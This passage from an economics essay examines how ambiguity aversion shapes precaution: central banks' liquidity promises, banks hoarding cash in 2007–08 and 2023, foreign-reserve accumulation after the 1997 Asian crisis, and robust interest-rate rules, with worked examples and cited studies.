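Suppose the traders are those in the last row of the table, and the central bank promises 0.2 to each trader who needs cash in the second wave. The promise makes traders less afraid of needing cash in the second wave, so they share their own cash differently, and those in either wave get 1.1. First-wave traders now get 1.1 of private cash instead of 1.0, although the central bank pays nothing unless the second wave comes.

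If the central bank instead promises 0.2 to each first-wave trader, traders in both waves again get 1.1 each. But only 0.9 of each first-wave trader's 1.1 is now private cash, because the traders have moved their own money to the second wave, which is the opposite of what the central bank wants.

| Promise | Direct value per unit | Value after traders respond | Chance of having to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
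| To the second wave only | 0.20 | 0.275 | 20% |
| To the first wave | 0.50 | 0.425 | 50% |

The early promise is worth more in total, but the central bank has to pay out on it much more often. For each unit the central bank expects to spend, the late promise is worth 1.375 and the early one 0.85.

The traders here have too much protection against the second wave, and they cut it when the central bank promises to cover that wave. Critics of central bank lending often warn of moral hazard, meaning that people protect themselves less when they expect a rescue, but in this case the response reduces an excess. Without ambiguity, the promise is worth only its direct value.

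The traders also have to believe the promise. If its direct value is less than its cost, the central bank will be tempted to break it when the second wave arrives, because the private cash will already have been used.

### British and American banks in 2007 and 2008

On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas suspended withdrawals from funds that held American mortgage securities because it could not work out what the securities were worth. Lending between banks froze. In *Precautionary Hoarding of Liquidity and Inter-Bank Markets*, Acharya and Merrouche (2010) found that the large settlement banks, through which most other British banks make payments, held about 30% more liquidity on average afterwards.

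To test whether this was precautionary, Acharya and Merrouche looked at days with heavy payments, when a bank is more likely to run short without warning. Banks can predict these days well because their timing depends on holidays and the ends of months and quarters. Before the crisis, settlement banks did not hold larger overnight reserves on such days. During the crisis, their reserves rose by about 0.27% for each 1% rise in the value of payments. Payments were about as large as before, so the change was in how banks responded to them.

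Weaker banks hoarded more liquidity. Reserves rose more at banks that later reported larger losses, and at those that relied less on retail deposits and more on borrowing from other banks. Reserves also responded about 50% more strongly to heavy payment days at banks with above-median losses.

Hoarding also made borrowing more expensive for everyone, including healthy banks. Before the crisis, an increase in reserves lowered overnight interest rates between banks, as expected when cash is plentiful. During the crisis, an increase slightly raised them because banks demanded higher rates to lend their cash.

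*Bank Liquidity Hoarding and the Financial Crisis* (Berrospide, 2013) uses data on about 7,500 US banking companies from 2005 to 2009. Banks held more cash when they had larger unrealised losses on their securities, especially when interbank markets were under stress. Berrospide classes a bank as a hoarder if the share of its assets that was liquid rose by more than three percentage points. Annual growth in bank lending fell by 12 percentage points between mid-2007 and the end of 2008, and Berrospide attributes 3.4 points of the fall at hoarding banks to precaution.

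This is the basis for the claim that precaution explains over a quarter of the fall in lending. That share applies to the hoarders, which seem to have been only about a fifth of the sample, so the share for the whole banking system was probably smaller. Causation could also run the other way, since a bank with few good loans to make will end up with more cash. Berrospide tried to deal with this by using each bank's predicted hoarding instead of its actual hoarding, and still found that hoarders lent less.

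### Ambiguity, risk or something else?

Acharya and Merrouche find that hoarding raised interest rates just as much on overnight loans backed by British government bonds as on unsecured ones. Lenders have little to lose from a default on the backed loans, which suggests that fear of default was not the only reason banks stopped lending. That fear may have mattered more for longer unsecured loans, such as three-month loans, where the premium rose from about 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

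Interest on reserves is another possible explanation. The Bank of England paid its policy rate on reserves both before and during the crisis, so the rate cannot explain the increase. During the crisis, the Bank let banks earn that rate on balances much further from their targets than before, which made large reserves more convenient, but Acharya and Merrouche adjust for this. In the United States, the Federal Reserve began to pay interest on reserves only in October 2008. Berrospide thinks this encouraged banks to hold cash instead of Treasury securities, which paid almost nothing. The interest does not explain why banks with larger losses on their securities hoarded more, because they earned the same rate as other banks.

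Ordinary risk is harder to rule out as an explanation for hoarding. A British bank that ran short could borrow from the Bank of England, but in 2007 this might have made investors suspect that it was insolvent. An expected-utility bank would hold larger reserves for that reason alone, and the most on heavy payment days. It would also hold more if its losses made it harder to borrow elsewhere. Caballero and Krishnamurthy's traders are all alike, so their model does not predict that weaker banks hoard more.

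Forced sales can also turn a small loss into a crisis, even when investors face no ambiguity. When prices fall, investors who have borrowed must sell assets to repay their lenders, which lowers prices further. Krishnamurthy (2009), in *Amplification Mechanisms in Liquidity Crises*, doubts that this fully explains the 2007 crisis, because banks had plenty of capital and cash at the start of that year and direct losses on subprime mortgages were at most $500 billion.

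Krishnamurthy shows how uncertainty about other people's needs could have made the crisis worse. Suppose two hedge funds rely on the same bank for emergency cash, and the bank can fully support only one of them at a time. Each fund has a 10% chance of needing cash. If their needs are independent, both will need it 1% of the time. A maxmin fund that does not know how their needs are related assumes that they always coincide, so it puts the chance that both need cash at 10%. If an asset worth 100 would sell for 75 when both funds need cash, the discount on its price today rises from 0.25 to 2.50.

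Caballero and Krishnamurthy propose a test to distinguish ambiguity aversion from strong risk aversion. A risk-averse bank becomes cautious whenever risk is high, but an ambiguity-averse one should react most to new kinds of shock. When the Penn Central railway defaulted on its short-term debt in 1970, many companies could no longer borrow in that market. Mercury Finance's default in 1997 was of similar size but had no such effect. The troubles of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management alarmed investors everywhere in 1998, while large losses at another fund, Amaranth, hardly disturbed markets in 2006. The crisis of 2007 also seems to fit the pattern of ambiguity aversion. Caballero and Krishnamurthy (2008) stress in *Musical chairs* that the securities involved were complex and had spread too quickly for anyone to know how they would behave under stress.

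These comparisons are suggestive, but Caballero and Krishnamurthy chose them with hindsight, and the cases differ in more than novelty. A bank that maximises expected utility and learns by Bayes' rule could also react more to a new kind of shock, because a surprise changes its beliefs more than a familiar event does. The test can therefore distinguish ambiguity aversion from strong risk aversion, but not from learning. Stronger evidence would be that banks agreed on the odds of each need for cash, yet withheld it from likely needs to cover unlikely ones. Neither Acharya and Merrouche nor Berrospide looked for this.

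### Runs that spread between unrelated banks

So far the ambiguity has been about who will need cash and when. In *Uncertainty Aversion and Systemic Risk* (Dicks and Fulghieri, 2018), depositors are instead unsure how well banks' loans will perform. Bad news about one bank can then cause a run on an unconnected bank.

In a simplified version, an investor has a deposit of 1 in each of two banks, A and B. She can withdraw each deposit now and get 1, or leave it in and get 2 if that bank's loans succeed and nothing if they fail. She thinks each bank's chance of success is between 40% and 90%. She also thinks the two chances multiply to 0.36, so if one is lower, the other must be higher. This rules out both banks having only a 40% chance, which she considers too unlikely to plan for.

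If she keeps both deposits, the worst case is a 60% chance for each bank. The deposits are then worth 2.4 together, more than the 2 she would get by withdrawing. If she had only one deposit, she would plan for a 40% chance at that bank, and the deposit would be worth only 0.8. Each deposit is therefore worth more to her when she also holds the other, which Dicks and Fulghieri call uncertainty hedging.

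Now suppose she learns that bank A's loans will pay less than 2 even if they succeed. The table compares her with an ambiguity-neutral investor who puts each bank's chance of success at 60%.

| Payment from bank A if its loans succeed | Ambiguity-neutral investor | Maxmin investor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Keeps both deposits | Keeps both deposits |
| 1.5 | Leaves A | Keeps both deposits |
| 1.2 | Leaves A | Leaves both banks |

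At 1.5, the maxmin investor keeps both deposits because the one in A still protects her in case B is the weak bank. At 1.2, the two deposits together are worth only 1.86 to her. Withdrawing only from A would give her 1.8, since she would then plan for the worst at B, so she withdraws from both. In this model, ambiguity aversion makes runs less common, but a run on one bank spreads to the other.

The result depends on her belief that the two banks cannot both be in their worst condition. If she thought they could, she would have valued each deposit at 0.8 from the start and made neither. In Caballero and Krishnamurthy's model, different traders face the mutually exclusive worst cases, and each plans for her own. Here one person faces both and takes into account that they cannot happen together.

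Banks can also end up making no risky loans at all. If bank B holds only safe assets, nobody wants a risky deposit in bank A alone, so A has to hold safe assets too, and vice versa. Dicks and Fulghieri describe this as a credit crunch. Giving the banks more cash does not end the crunch, because they are not short of cash. If ambiguity about the whole economy is great enough, the crunch is the only possible outcome.

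Their advice to central banks therefore differs from Caballero and Krishnamurthy's. After a large enough shock, the central bank must support healthy banks or buy their risky assets, in addition to rescuing the bank in trouble.

Ordinary risk aversion can also produce contagion. Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner showed in 2004 that investors who lose money at one bank may become more risk averse and withdraw from another. This requires losses large enough to make investors noticeably poorer, whereas ambiguity can spread a run after a fairly small shock. Dicks and Fulghieri suggest looking at whether runs spread between banks that share depositors, but do not test this.

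### The shocks of 2020 and 2023

American banks can borrow from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders. Brown, Huther and Pigg note that this borrowing rose considerably in the months before the worst of the 2008 crisis, and again when the pandemic began in early 2020. The pandemic was a new kind of shock, which made banks' cash needs more ambiguous, and companies were rushing to raise cash, which made those needs larger. Once the Federal Reserve and the government had put large amounts of money into the economy, the borrowing fell by more than half.

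In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after a run by its depositors. Over the next three weeks, according to S&amp;P Global (2023), American banks increased their borrowing from sources other than deposits by $479 billion and their cash by $404 billion. Much of the cash came from the Federal Reserve, whose emergency lending added about $440 billion to reserves within days, BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported. Such lending raises the total cash in the banking system whether or not banks want to hold more, so the increase alone doesn't show that banks were hoarding.

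*Deposit outflows after SVB collapse concentrated among superregionals*, a news report on a New York Fed study, explains that deposits mostly moved from fairly large regional banks to even larger ones. Yet banks of all sizes borrowed, including many that were not losing large sums. The study concludes that much of the borrowing was precautionary.

Banks also borrowed partly because the terms were generous. One of the Federal Reserve's new programmes lent against bonds at their face value, even if their market price had fallen well below it. Kotidis, Siemer and Zlate (2024) find that, on average, banks replaced 7 cents of each dollar of lost deposits with loans from this programme, but banks with especially large losses on their securities replaced 26 cents.

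Bankers had long known that bonds lose value when interest rates rise and that uninsured depositors may run, so the episode gives little support to the idea that banks become cautious only in response to a new kind of shock. Bankers were less familiar with how quickly depositors could withdraw their money.

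## Foreign-currency reserves after the 1997 Asian crisis

Countries can run short of cash in a crisis too. Many have dollar debts that foreign lenders normally renew at maturity. If the lenders refuse, the country has to find dollars elsewhere, because its central bank cannot print them. Governments therefore hold reserves of foreign currency, mostly in safe dollar and euro assets.

Economists call an abrupt loss of foreign lending a sudden stop. A country can spend what it produces, plus what it borrows from abroad, plus what it takes out of its reserves, so reserves can fill the gap when borrowing stops. In *International Reserves in Emerging Market Countries*, Jeanne (2007) found that in the average sudden stop, inflows of foreign capital fell by almost 10% of the previous year's output, but the country's spending fell by only 3%. If governments had not used their reserves, spending would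 have fallen by 9%. This may exaggerate the benefit, because some of the money might have stayed if the government had not been selling dollars.

When capital inflows to Uruguay fell by 26% of GDP in 2002, the government used reserves, many of them borrowed from the International Monetary Fund, to repay people withdrawing dollars from banks. Spending still fell by 14% of GDP.

### Reserves before and after 1997

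In 1997, foreign lenders pulled out of Thailand, Indonesia, South Korea, Malaysia and the Philippines, and these countries suffered their largest losses of capital and reserves in decades. Such sudden stops were familiar in Latin America but fairly new in Asia. Many governments concluded that sound economic policies would not protect them from a panic that began elsewhere. In a 2005 survey that Jeanne cites, central bankers in developing countries said they built up reserves mainly to protect against volatile capital flows.

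At the end of 1994, the world's governments held $1.25 trillion in reserves, excluding gold. By May 2002 they held $2.22 trillion, and Asian developing economies' share had risen from 30.5% to 38% (Aizenman and Marion, 2003, *The high demand for international reserves in the Far East*). The total reached $13.22 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Dollar's Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold*). The dollar's share fell slightly that quarter because holdings of euros rose (Central Banking, 2026, *Dollar's share of foreign reserves fell slightly in Q2*).

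Most of this growth happened more than ten years ago. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), Brad Setser and Alex Etra point out that total reserves have changed little over the past decade, while other public bodies have built up large foreign assets. China's state banks now hold almost as much in foreign assets as its central bank. Official reserves therefore understate how much foreign wealth some governments could draw on in a crisis.

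Governments have traditionally used rules of thumb to decide how much foreign currency to hold in reserve. One is to hold enough to cover three months of imports. Another, the Greenspan–Guidotti rule, is to cover all foreign debt due within a year, so that the country could go a year without new loans. A third is to hold 5% to 20% of broad money, which is roughly cash plus bank deposits, because residents may try to move their savings abroad. By 2005, emerging-market countries held reserves worth almost seven months of imports and five times their short-term debt.

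### A formula for insurance against a sudden stop

These rules ignore the cost of holding reserves and the chance of needing them. Jeanne and Rancière (2011), in *The Optimal Level of International Reserves For Emerging Market Countries*, derive a formula that includes both. Jeanne's 2007 paper has a simpler version:

R = L + ΔY − [1 − (1 + δ/π)^(−1/σ)].

R is the best level of reserves, L is the debt that lenders refuse to renew in a crisis, and ΔY is the output lost, all as shares of GDP. The chance of a crisis in a given year is π, and relative risk aversion is σ. The yearly cost of reserves, δ, is the extra return the country could earn on assets it cannot sell quickly.

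Reserves of L + ΔY would keep consumption at its normal level during a crisis. The term in square brackets is the fall in consumption that the country accepts because full cover is expensive. An extra unit of reserves costs δ every year but helps only in a crisis. The country therefore adds reserves until π times the extra value of a unit of consumption in a crisis equals δ.

In Jeanne's baseline, L and ΔY are each 10% of GDP, π is 10%, δ is 3% and σ is 2. Covering both L and ΔY in full would take reserves of 20% of GDP. The term in brackets is 1 − 1.3^(−1/2), or 12.3%, so the best level of reserves is 7.7% of GDP. The Greenspan–Guidotti rule would require 10%.

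The published version gives 9.1%. Mihailov and Nasir (2022), in *Sudden Stops, Productivity and the Optimal Level of International Reserves*, add investment and production and get 7.5%. They explain that a country with more capital can offer it to lenders as security, so it needs fewer reserves.

### What a maxmin planner would add

All these calculations assume that the government knows the odds of a crisis. Under maxmin, the planner uses the highest π and the highest ΔY that she considers possible, because a more likely or more costly crisis is worse at any level of reserves. The table illustrates this with Jeanne's formula, keeping L at 10% of GDP. It is not an estimate of what any country needs.

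| Yearly chance of a crisis | Output loss 5% | Output loss 10% | Output loss 15% | Output loss 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 7.7 | 12.7 | 17.7 |
| 15% | 6.3 | 11.3 | 16.3 | 21.3 |
| 25% | 9.5 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 24.5 |

Suppose the planner thinks that the chance of a crisis and the resulting output loss are each between 5% and 15%. Under maxmin, she holds reserves of 16.3% of GDP. If she were neutral towards ambiguity, gave equal weight to the two ends of each range and treated the chance and the loss as independent, she would hold 8.1%, so ambiguity aversion doubles her reserves. If her ranges extended to a 25% chance and a 20% loss, the highest values in Jeanne's range, she would hold 24.5% under maxmin.

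Doubt about the probability of a crisis can raise reserves only as far as full cover, which is 20% of GDP in the baseline, because she would not want more even if she were sure that a crisis was coming. Doubt about the size of the loss has no such limit, since each extra percentage point of feared loss adds a percentage point of reserves.

The planner may also be unsure of δ, the cost of holding reserves. Jeanne considers values from 1% to 6%, and a maxmin planner would assume 6%. In the first example, this assumption cuts reserves from 16.3% to 9.5% of GDP, which removes most of what ambiguity aversion had added.

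### Why Asian reserves are hard to explain

Jeanne also estimated each country's chance of a sudden stop from its exchange rate, growth, debts and trade balance. For China in 2000, the estimate was 2.7%. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the formula gives no reserves if the chance is below about 5%, so the best level was zero for China, South Korea and Malaysia. For all the emerging-market countries in the sample, the formula predicted reserves of $234 billion in total, but together they held more than $650 billion. Most of the difference was in Asia. Latin American countries held slightly less than predicted.

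Reserves might be worth more if they also made crises less likely, acting as self-protection as well as self-insurance. Jeanne found that countries with more reserves relative to their short-term debt were less likely to have a currency crisis. The result held in all 16 versions of the test for currency crises, but in none of the 16 for sudden stops. It may also overstate the benefit, because a government that spends its reserves defending the currency may only delay a crisis. If the estimated effect is accurate, it could raise the best level of reserves to 23% of GDP.

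Even this does not explain the buildup of reserves in Asia, where the estimated risk of a crisis was already so low that reducing it further was worth little. The reserves that Asian countries added between 2000 and 2005 would be justified only if one of the two types of crisis cost more than 60% of GDP, which Jeanne considers unrealistic.

In *Are Reserves and Precautionary Lending Complement or Substitute?* (Rancière, 2010), the same countries' reserves look much less excessive. These calculations assume the baseline 10% chance of a crisis and that another crisis would reduce each country's output by as much as the last one did. All figures are percentages of GDP.

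| Country | Output lost in 1997–98 | Best reserves, σ = 2 | Best reserves, σ = 10 | Actual reserves, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 14 | 16 | 22 | 25 |
| Malaysia | 17 | 20 | 26 | 51 |
| Philippines | 6 | 9 | 15 | 16 |
| Thailand | 17 | 19 | 25 | 29 |

The disagreement is largely about the probability of a crisis. A government that believed Jeanne's estimates for 2000 would see little need for insurance, while one that had just lived through 1997 might not trust any estimate based on its trade balance and growth rate. Ambiguity aversion could therefore explain part of the gap. But Malaysia's reserves were about twice the highest figure in either table, so explaining them would require that the government feared very large losses or had some other motive.

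### Exports or insurance?

A popular alternative explanation is that Asian governments bought dollars to keep their currencies cheap and their exports competitive. On this view, often called mercantilist, reserves are a by-product of trade policy. How countries paid for their reserves offers some support for this view. Between 2000 and 2005, net inflows of foreign capital paid for only 37% of the increase in Asia's reserves, and export earnings paid for much of the rest. Latin American countries, by contrast, ran current-account deficits and relied entirely on capital inflows.

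Direct tests of the two motives, insurance and export promotion, mostly favour insurance. Aizenman and Lee (2005), in *International Reserves*, find that variables associated with export promotion have a statistically significant effect on reserves, but a much smaller one than other variables. After a crisis, countries in the affected region built up reserves, while countries elsewhere mostly did not. This looks like a response to danger, although neighbouring countries also compete for the same export markets.

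In *Optimal Holdings of International Reserves*, Calvo, Izquierdo and Loo-Kung (2012) find no clear evidence for the mercantilist motive, but they do find that Asia held more reserves than insurance could justify and Eastern Europe held fewer. Whether a country seemed to have a lender of last resort explains part of these gaps.

Aizenman and Marion predicted the reserves of about 125 developing countries from population, income per head, imports, and the volatility of exports and exchange rates. Their equation predicted Asian reserves well up to 1996, if anything overestimating them, but greatly underestimated those of several Asian countries afterwards. They suggest that governments came to expect more trouble borrowing abroad or became more averse to losses. Loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than equal gains, differs from ambiguity aversion because it can apply when the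 odds are known.

None of the studies described so far models ambiguity. In the models of Jeanne, of Jeanne and Rancière, and of Mihailov and Nasir, the planner knows the probability of a crisis. The regressions cannot separate ambiguity from risk, because a crisis can increase both.

### A robust-control model of South Korea

Lee and Luk (2018), in *The Asian Financial Crisis and international reserve accumulation*, model ambiguity using Hansen and Sargent's robust permanent-income model. In their version, a government consumes part of the nation's income on behalf of its citizens and saves the rest as reserves.

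Lee and Luk first fitted the model to quarterly Korean data from 1965 to 2015, assuming the government had no doubts. They found a break in the last quarter of 1997, when South Korea accepted an IMF rescue. The best-fitting quarterly discount factor rose from 0.9814 before the break to 0.9912 after it, so the government seemed to have become more patient.

Since doubt and patience affect saving in the same way in this model, Lee and Luk assume that the government's true patience stayed the same and its doubts grew. They use the extra return on Korean shares to estimate how much the government doubted its model before 1997. The penalty parameter θ then falls from 0.413 to 0.341, and the detection error probability falls from 0.25 to 0.19. The government's worst case becomes more extreme, but it would still be hard for an analyst to distinguish from the approximating model. In a version that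 matches average reserves in each period, the change in apparent patience accounts for about 24% of the increase in reserves over five years.

That 24% depends on treating patience as fixed. Anything else that made the government save more, such as a wish to keep the currency cheap, could also look like greater patience and therefore like greater doubt. Ordinary prudence, which the model's quadratic utility rules out, could have the same effect. The underlying discount factor of 0.9566 implies that the government discounts the future by about 19% a year, which seems far too impatient. The model also leaves out sudden stops, the danger that made reserves attractive.

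Surveys give some independent support. Lee and Luk note that the average business outlook among Korean manufacturers fell from 103.6 before the crisis to 86.1 afterwards, on a scale where 100 is neutral, while its variability stayed the same. A worst-case model that lowers average income would produce this pattern, but so would an accurate forecast of slower growth. Thai data show a similar break after the crisis, though Lee and Luk did not estimate how much of it was due to doubt.

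### Spending reserves or borrowing instead

In the 2008 crisis, many emerging-market governments spent only a small part of their reserves. Lee and Luk cite studies in which countries that had more reserves before the crisis did better during and after it. Rancière is more cautious, noting in the slides *Country Insurance Through International Reserves* that direct evidence of a benefit is hard to find. Countries with greater underlying risks tend to hold more reserves, so comparing countries can hide the benefit. It is also hard to know how a country would have fared without reserves.

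Unspent reserves may still have helped by reassuring lenders. A government does not know how long a crisis will last, and the slides suggest that a small crisis can make a complete collapse seem more likely. An ambiguity-averse government might therefore keep its reserves for a worse phase that never comes, as the traders in Caballero and Krishnamurthy's model hold back cash for a second wave.

Borrowing arrangements could in principle replace some reserves. One is a swap line, under which a central bank lends its own currency to another central bank in exchange for that bank's currency. In October 2008 the US Federal Reserve offered lines of $30 billion each to Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea. Most other emerging economies received none, so a government could not have counted on getting one.

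The IMF also lends in crises and offers some countries credit lines beforehand. But Aizenman and Marion point out that a rescue is not guaranteed and comes with strict conditions. Rancière adds that the IMF can cancel a credit line, or a country can stop qualifying for it, while a country keeps its own reserves. In Rancière's account, the Asian crisis convinced governments that IMF protection was not very effective and that they should insure themselves. Like the homeowner who doubts her insurer, they relied less on the protection they doubted, but they had a safer substitute that she lacks, so their distrust led them to hold more reserves.

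More reliable credit lines would not necessarily reduce reserves either. Suppose a panic is impossible if a country's reserves and credit line add up to at least 50% of GDP, and otherwise has the baseline 10% chance each year. Without a credit line, preventing panics would cost 1.5% of GDP a year at δ = 3%. The country instead holds reserves of 7.7% and accepts occasional crises, which costs slightly less, about 1.4%. With a credit line worth 20% of GDP, it needs reserves of only 30% to prevent panics, at a cost of 0.9% a year. Relying on the line alone would cost 1.0%, because crises would still reduce output. The credit line therefore raises the country's reserves from 7.7% to 30% of GDP.

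### The cost of holding reserves

The cost of reserves depends on what the country would otherwise do with the money. If it would invest in factories or roads, Jeanne puts the lost return at about 6% a year. By this measure, the average emerging-market country gave up 0.93% of GDP a year between 2000 and 2005, and the average Asian one 1.29%. If it would instead repay foreign debt, the cost is the interest on that debt minus the return on reserves, which averaged 1.06% of GDP. Jeanne argues that this measure is too high, because part of the interest compensates lenders for the risk of default. Counting only the difference between long-term and short-term US interest rates lowers the cost to 0.32%.

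Reserves can also affect interest rates in the rest of the world. The reserves that emerging-market countries accumulated between 2000 and 2005 equaled about 40% of the US current-account deficit in that period, and Jeanne suggests they may have helped keep global interest rates low. If governments' demand pushes down the return on safe dollar assets in particular, each country that adds to its reserves makes insurance more expensive for the others.

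## Does model doubt make central banks act less or more?

A government that distrusts its estimate of the next crisis can hold more dollars. A central bank that distrusts its model of the economy has no such obvious precaution when it sets its interest rate, because too large a rise may cause a recession and too small a rise may let inflation take hold. Whether doubt should make the bank move its rate more or less depends on which part of the model it doubts, and on whether a larger move would increase or reduce the effect of an error in that part.

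### Doubt about what the interest rate does

Suppose inflation will miss its target by a gap of y unless the bank acts. A move of size i closes the gap by i on average, but the effect of each unit is uncertain, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average squared gap is then

(y − i)² + 0.25i².

The first term shrinks as the bank approaches full correction, but the second grows with the size of the move. The best choice is i = y/1.25, or 80% of the full correction. With y = 1, full correction closes the gap on average but has an expected loss of 0.25. The smaller move leaves an average gap of 0.2 but lowers the expected loss to 0.20.

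This result, known as attenuation, comes from *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967). Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, used it to advise central banks to work out the best move as if the model were right, then do less. The advice does not apply when the bank knows what its tool does but expects other unpredictable shocks to inflation. In that case it should make the full correction, because a smaller move would not protect it from those shocks.

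The central bank in Brainard's model knows the probabilities, so it faces risk in Knight's sense, as the Bank of England paper *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* points out. Barlevy's review *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (2010) works out what a maxmin bank would do if it knew only the range of possible effects. If the whole range is positive, the bank picks the move that would miss its target by the same amount at either end of the range.

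| Possible effect of each unit | Maxmin move | Largest possible miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.00y | 0.50y |
| 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.67y | 0.67y |
| 0.2 to 1.2 | 1.43y | 0.71y |
| −0.1 to 2.1 | 0 | 1.00y |

When the range of possible strengths for its tool is centred on 1, the bank makes the full correction. It does less if the tool might be much stronger than expected, and more if it might be much weaker. If the bank does not know whether a higher rate raises or lowers inflation, it does nothing, because any move could widen the gap.

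The switch to doing nothing is abrupt. If the effect lies between 0.01 and 1.99, the bank makes the full correction and can miss by at most 0.99y. If the range is −0.01 to 2.01, full correction could miss by 1.01y, so the bank does nothing and misses by y. To avoid a possible extra miss of 0.01y, it forgoes a correction that would close the whole gap if the effect were 1. Barlevy, who is otherwise fairly sympathetic to robust policy, admits some people may find this unappealing.

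### Doubt about how long a shock will last

Now suppose the bank knows what its tool does but not how persistent the gap is. If the gap is y today, it will be ρy − i next period, with ρ somewhere between 0.5 and 1. Large moves in the interest rate are also costly, so the bank minimises

(ρy − i)² + i².

If the bank knows ρ, its best choice is i = ρy/2. A bank that plans for ρ = 0.75, the middle of the range, chooses i = 0.375y. A maxmin bank plans for a shock that does not fade at all, ρ = 1, and chooses i = 0.5y, a third more. The table shows the losses when y = 1.

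| True persistence ρ | Loss with i = 0.375 | Loss with i = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

In Brainard's case, a larger move exposes the bank more to the number it doesn't know. Here the exposure comes from the part of the shock that the bank leaves uncorrected, so a larger move reduces the exposure. A similar distinction applied to the company choosing between building and selling its factory project.

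The response in this example is stronger only because of the worst-case rule. A bank that gave equal weight to ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 1 and minimised its average loss would choose 0.375y. Savage, who considered maxmin too pessimistic, proposed in 1951 to minimise the largest possible regret, which here is the extra loss the bank suffers from not knowing ρ. His rule also gives 0.375y.

Over many periods, though, even ordinary averaging can call for a stronger response. Barlevy shows this with a simplified version of a 1999 model by Thomas Sargent, in which moving the interest rate carries no penalty and the bank offsets a fixed share of last period's shock. Suppose the persistence of shocks, ρ, is between 0.5 and 0.9. If the bank knew that ρ was 0.7, it would offset 70%. A maxmin bank offsets 77%, and a bank that gives equal weight to the two extremes and minimises its average loss offsets 82%. Both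 offset more than 70% because persistent shocks build up, so a given error in the bank's response does more damage when ρ is high.

### Why robust interest-rate rules are often stronger

Economists often describe monetary policy with a Taylor rule, which sets the interest rate according to inflation and the output gap (how far output is above or below its sustainable level). John Taylor's original version raises the rate by 1.5 percentage points for each extra point of inflation and by 0.5 for each point of the output gap.

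Giannoni (*Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, 2002) looked for the best such rule in a small model of the US economy in which people look ahead. Demand depends on the difference between the real interest rate and a "natural" rate that would keep output at its sustainable level. The natural rate moves unpredictably, and if the central bank fully matched each change, inflation and output would stay on target. But the bank also aims to avoid volatile interest rates, so it matches the changes only partly.

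The bank does not know how strongly spending responds to interest rates, or how strongly prices respond to spending. In the worst case, both responses are strong. This makes the interest rate a more powerful tool, which was a reason to do less in Brainard's setting. But it also increases the damage when the bank does not match a movement in the natural rate. The bank can protect itself by following the natural rate more closely, and if it matched the rate exactly, the strength of the two responses would not matter.

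The table compares the two rules when the response to the output gap is fixed at 0.5.

| Rule | Response to inflation | Loss if the estimates are right | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.22 | 2.28 | 3.30 |
| Robust | 8.29 | 2.46 | 3.02 |

The response to inflation almost quadruples under the robust rule, but inflation moves much less, so the interest rate is less volatile than the larger response suggests. If the estimates are right, Giannoni's figures imply that the interest rate follows about 83% of a change in the natural rate instead of 70%, and is about 19% more volatile.

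A robust bank can also act more strongly for one goal and less strongly for another. In an example Barlevy bases on Giannoni's work, the bank cares about both inflation and output and is unsure of the trade-off between them. Suppose a shock adds one point to inflation. The bank's best guess is that each point of lost output lowers inflation by one point, but the true figure could be from 0.5 to 1.5. If it gives equal weight to the squared inflation and output gaps and trusts its guess, it lets inflation rise by 0.5. Under maxmin, it plans for the worst case of 0.5, where lowering inflation requires more lost output, and lets inflation rise by 0.8.

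In *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, Onatski and Stock (2002) used another model of the US economy, in which inflation and output depend on their own past values. They varied the kind of error the bank guards against.

| What the bank guards against | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shocks only | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Any errors or shocks of limited average size | 6.42 | 2.75 |
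| Any errors or shocks of limited peak size | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| Changing errors in any of the model's coefficients | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Changing errors only in how rates affect output and output affects inflation | 3.0 | 1.73 |

Onatski and Stock attribute the strongest rules to a particularly bad possibility, an economy that is unstable on its own and hardly responds to interest rates. Inflation in such an economy would keep moving away from its target unless the central bank responded very strongly. In Barlevy's example, a bank did nothing because it feared its tool might be useless or harmful, but inaction there left the gap unchanged.

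The rules become less aggressive as the bank's doubt becomes more specific. If the errors in the coefficients are fixed over time, the rule that withstands the most doubt responds less to inflation than the ordinary rule does. Onatski and Stock chose the last few rules to keep the economy stable under as much doubt as possible, rather than to minimise the worst-case loss, so these rules are not fully comparable with the others. In a simpler model, Onatski and Stock prove that if the bank doubts only the effect of output on inflation, the ordinary rules already withstand as much doubt as any rule can.

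Early studies mostly found that robust rules respond more strongly, and in 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, noted that concern about worst cases might amplify a central bank's response. Later results are mixed. *Monetary Policy Attenuation as Robust Response to Misspecified Dynamics* finds less aggressive robust rules in an estimated US model in which people look ahead, as in Giannoni's. Pearlman (2019) weights several models by how well they forecast, and finds that a rule designed for all of them is more aggressive than rules designed for a single model, but changes interest rates more gradually.

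### Are the worst cases plausible?

Lars Svensson objects that a robust rule may be based on models that almost nobody would believe. The models at the edge of the bank's range determine its policy, even though the bank might judge them very unlikely if it assigned them probabilities.

Giannoni's results give some support to this objection. The robust rule lowers the loss by 0.28 in the worst case and raises it by 0.18 if the estimates are right. If these were the only two possibilities, the worst case would need a probability of about 40% for the robust rule to do better on average. That seems far too high, because in the worst case both unknown numbers are at the edge of their 95% confidence intervals at once.

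Barlevy replies that banks turn to robust rules because they cannot assign probabilities, and without probabilities nobody can show that the worst case is unlikely. The bank can also exclude models that past data would easily reject, as Hansen and Sargent do with detection error probabilities. And a rule that does well in the worst case usually does well in similar cases. These replies are reasonable for a bank that has no idea of the odds, but less convincing when the range comes from statistical estimates, as Giannoni's does.

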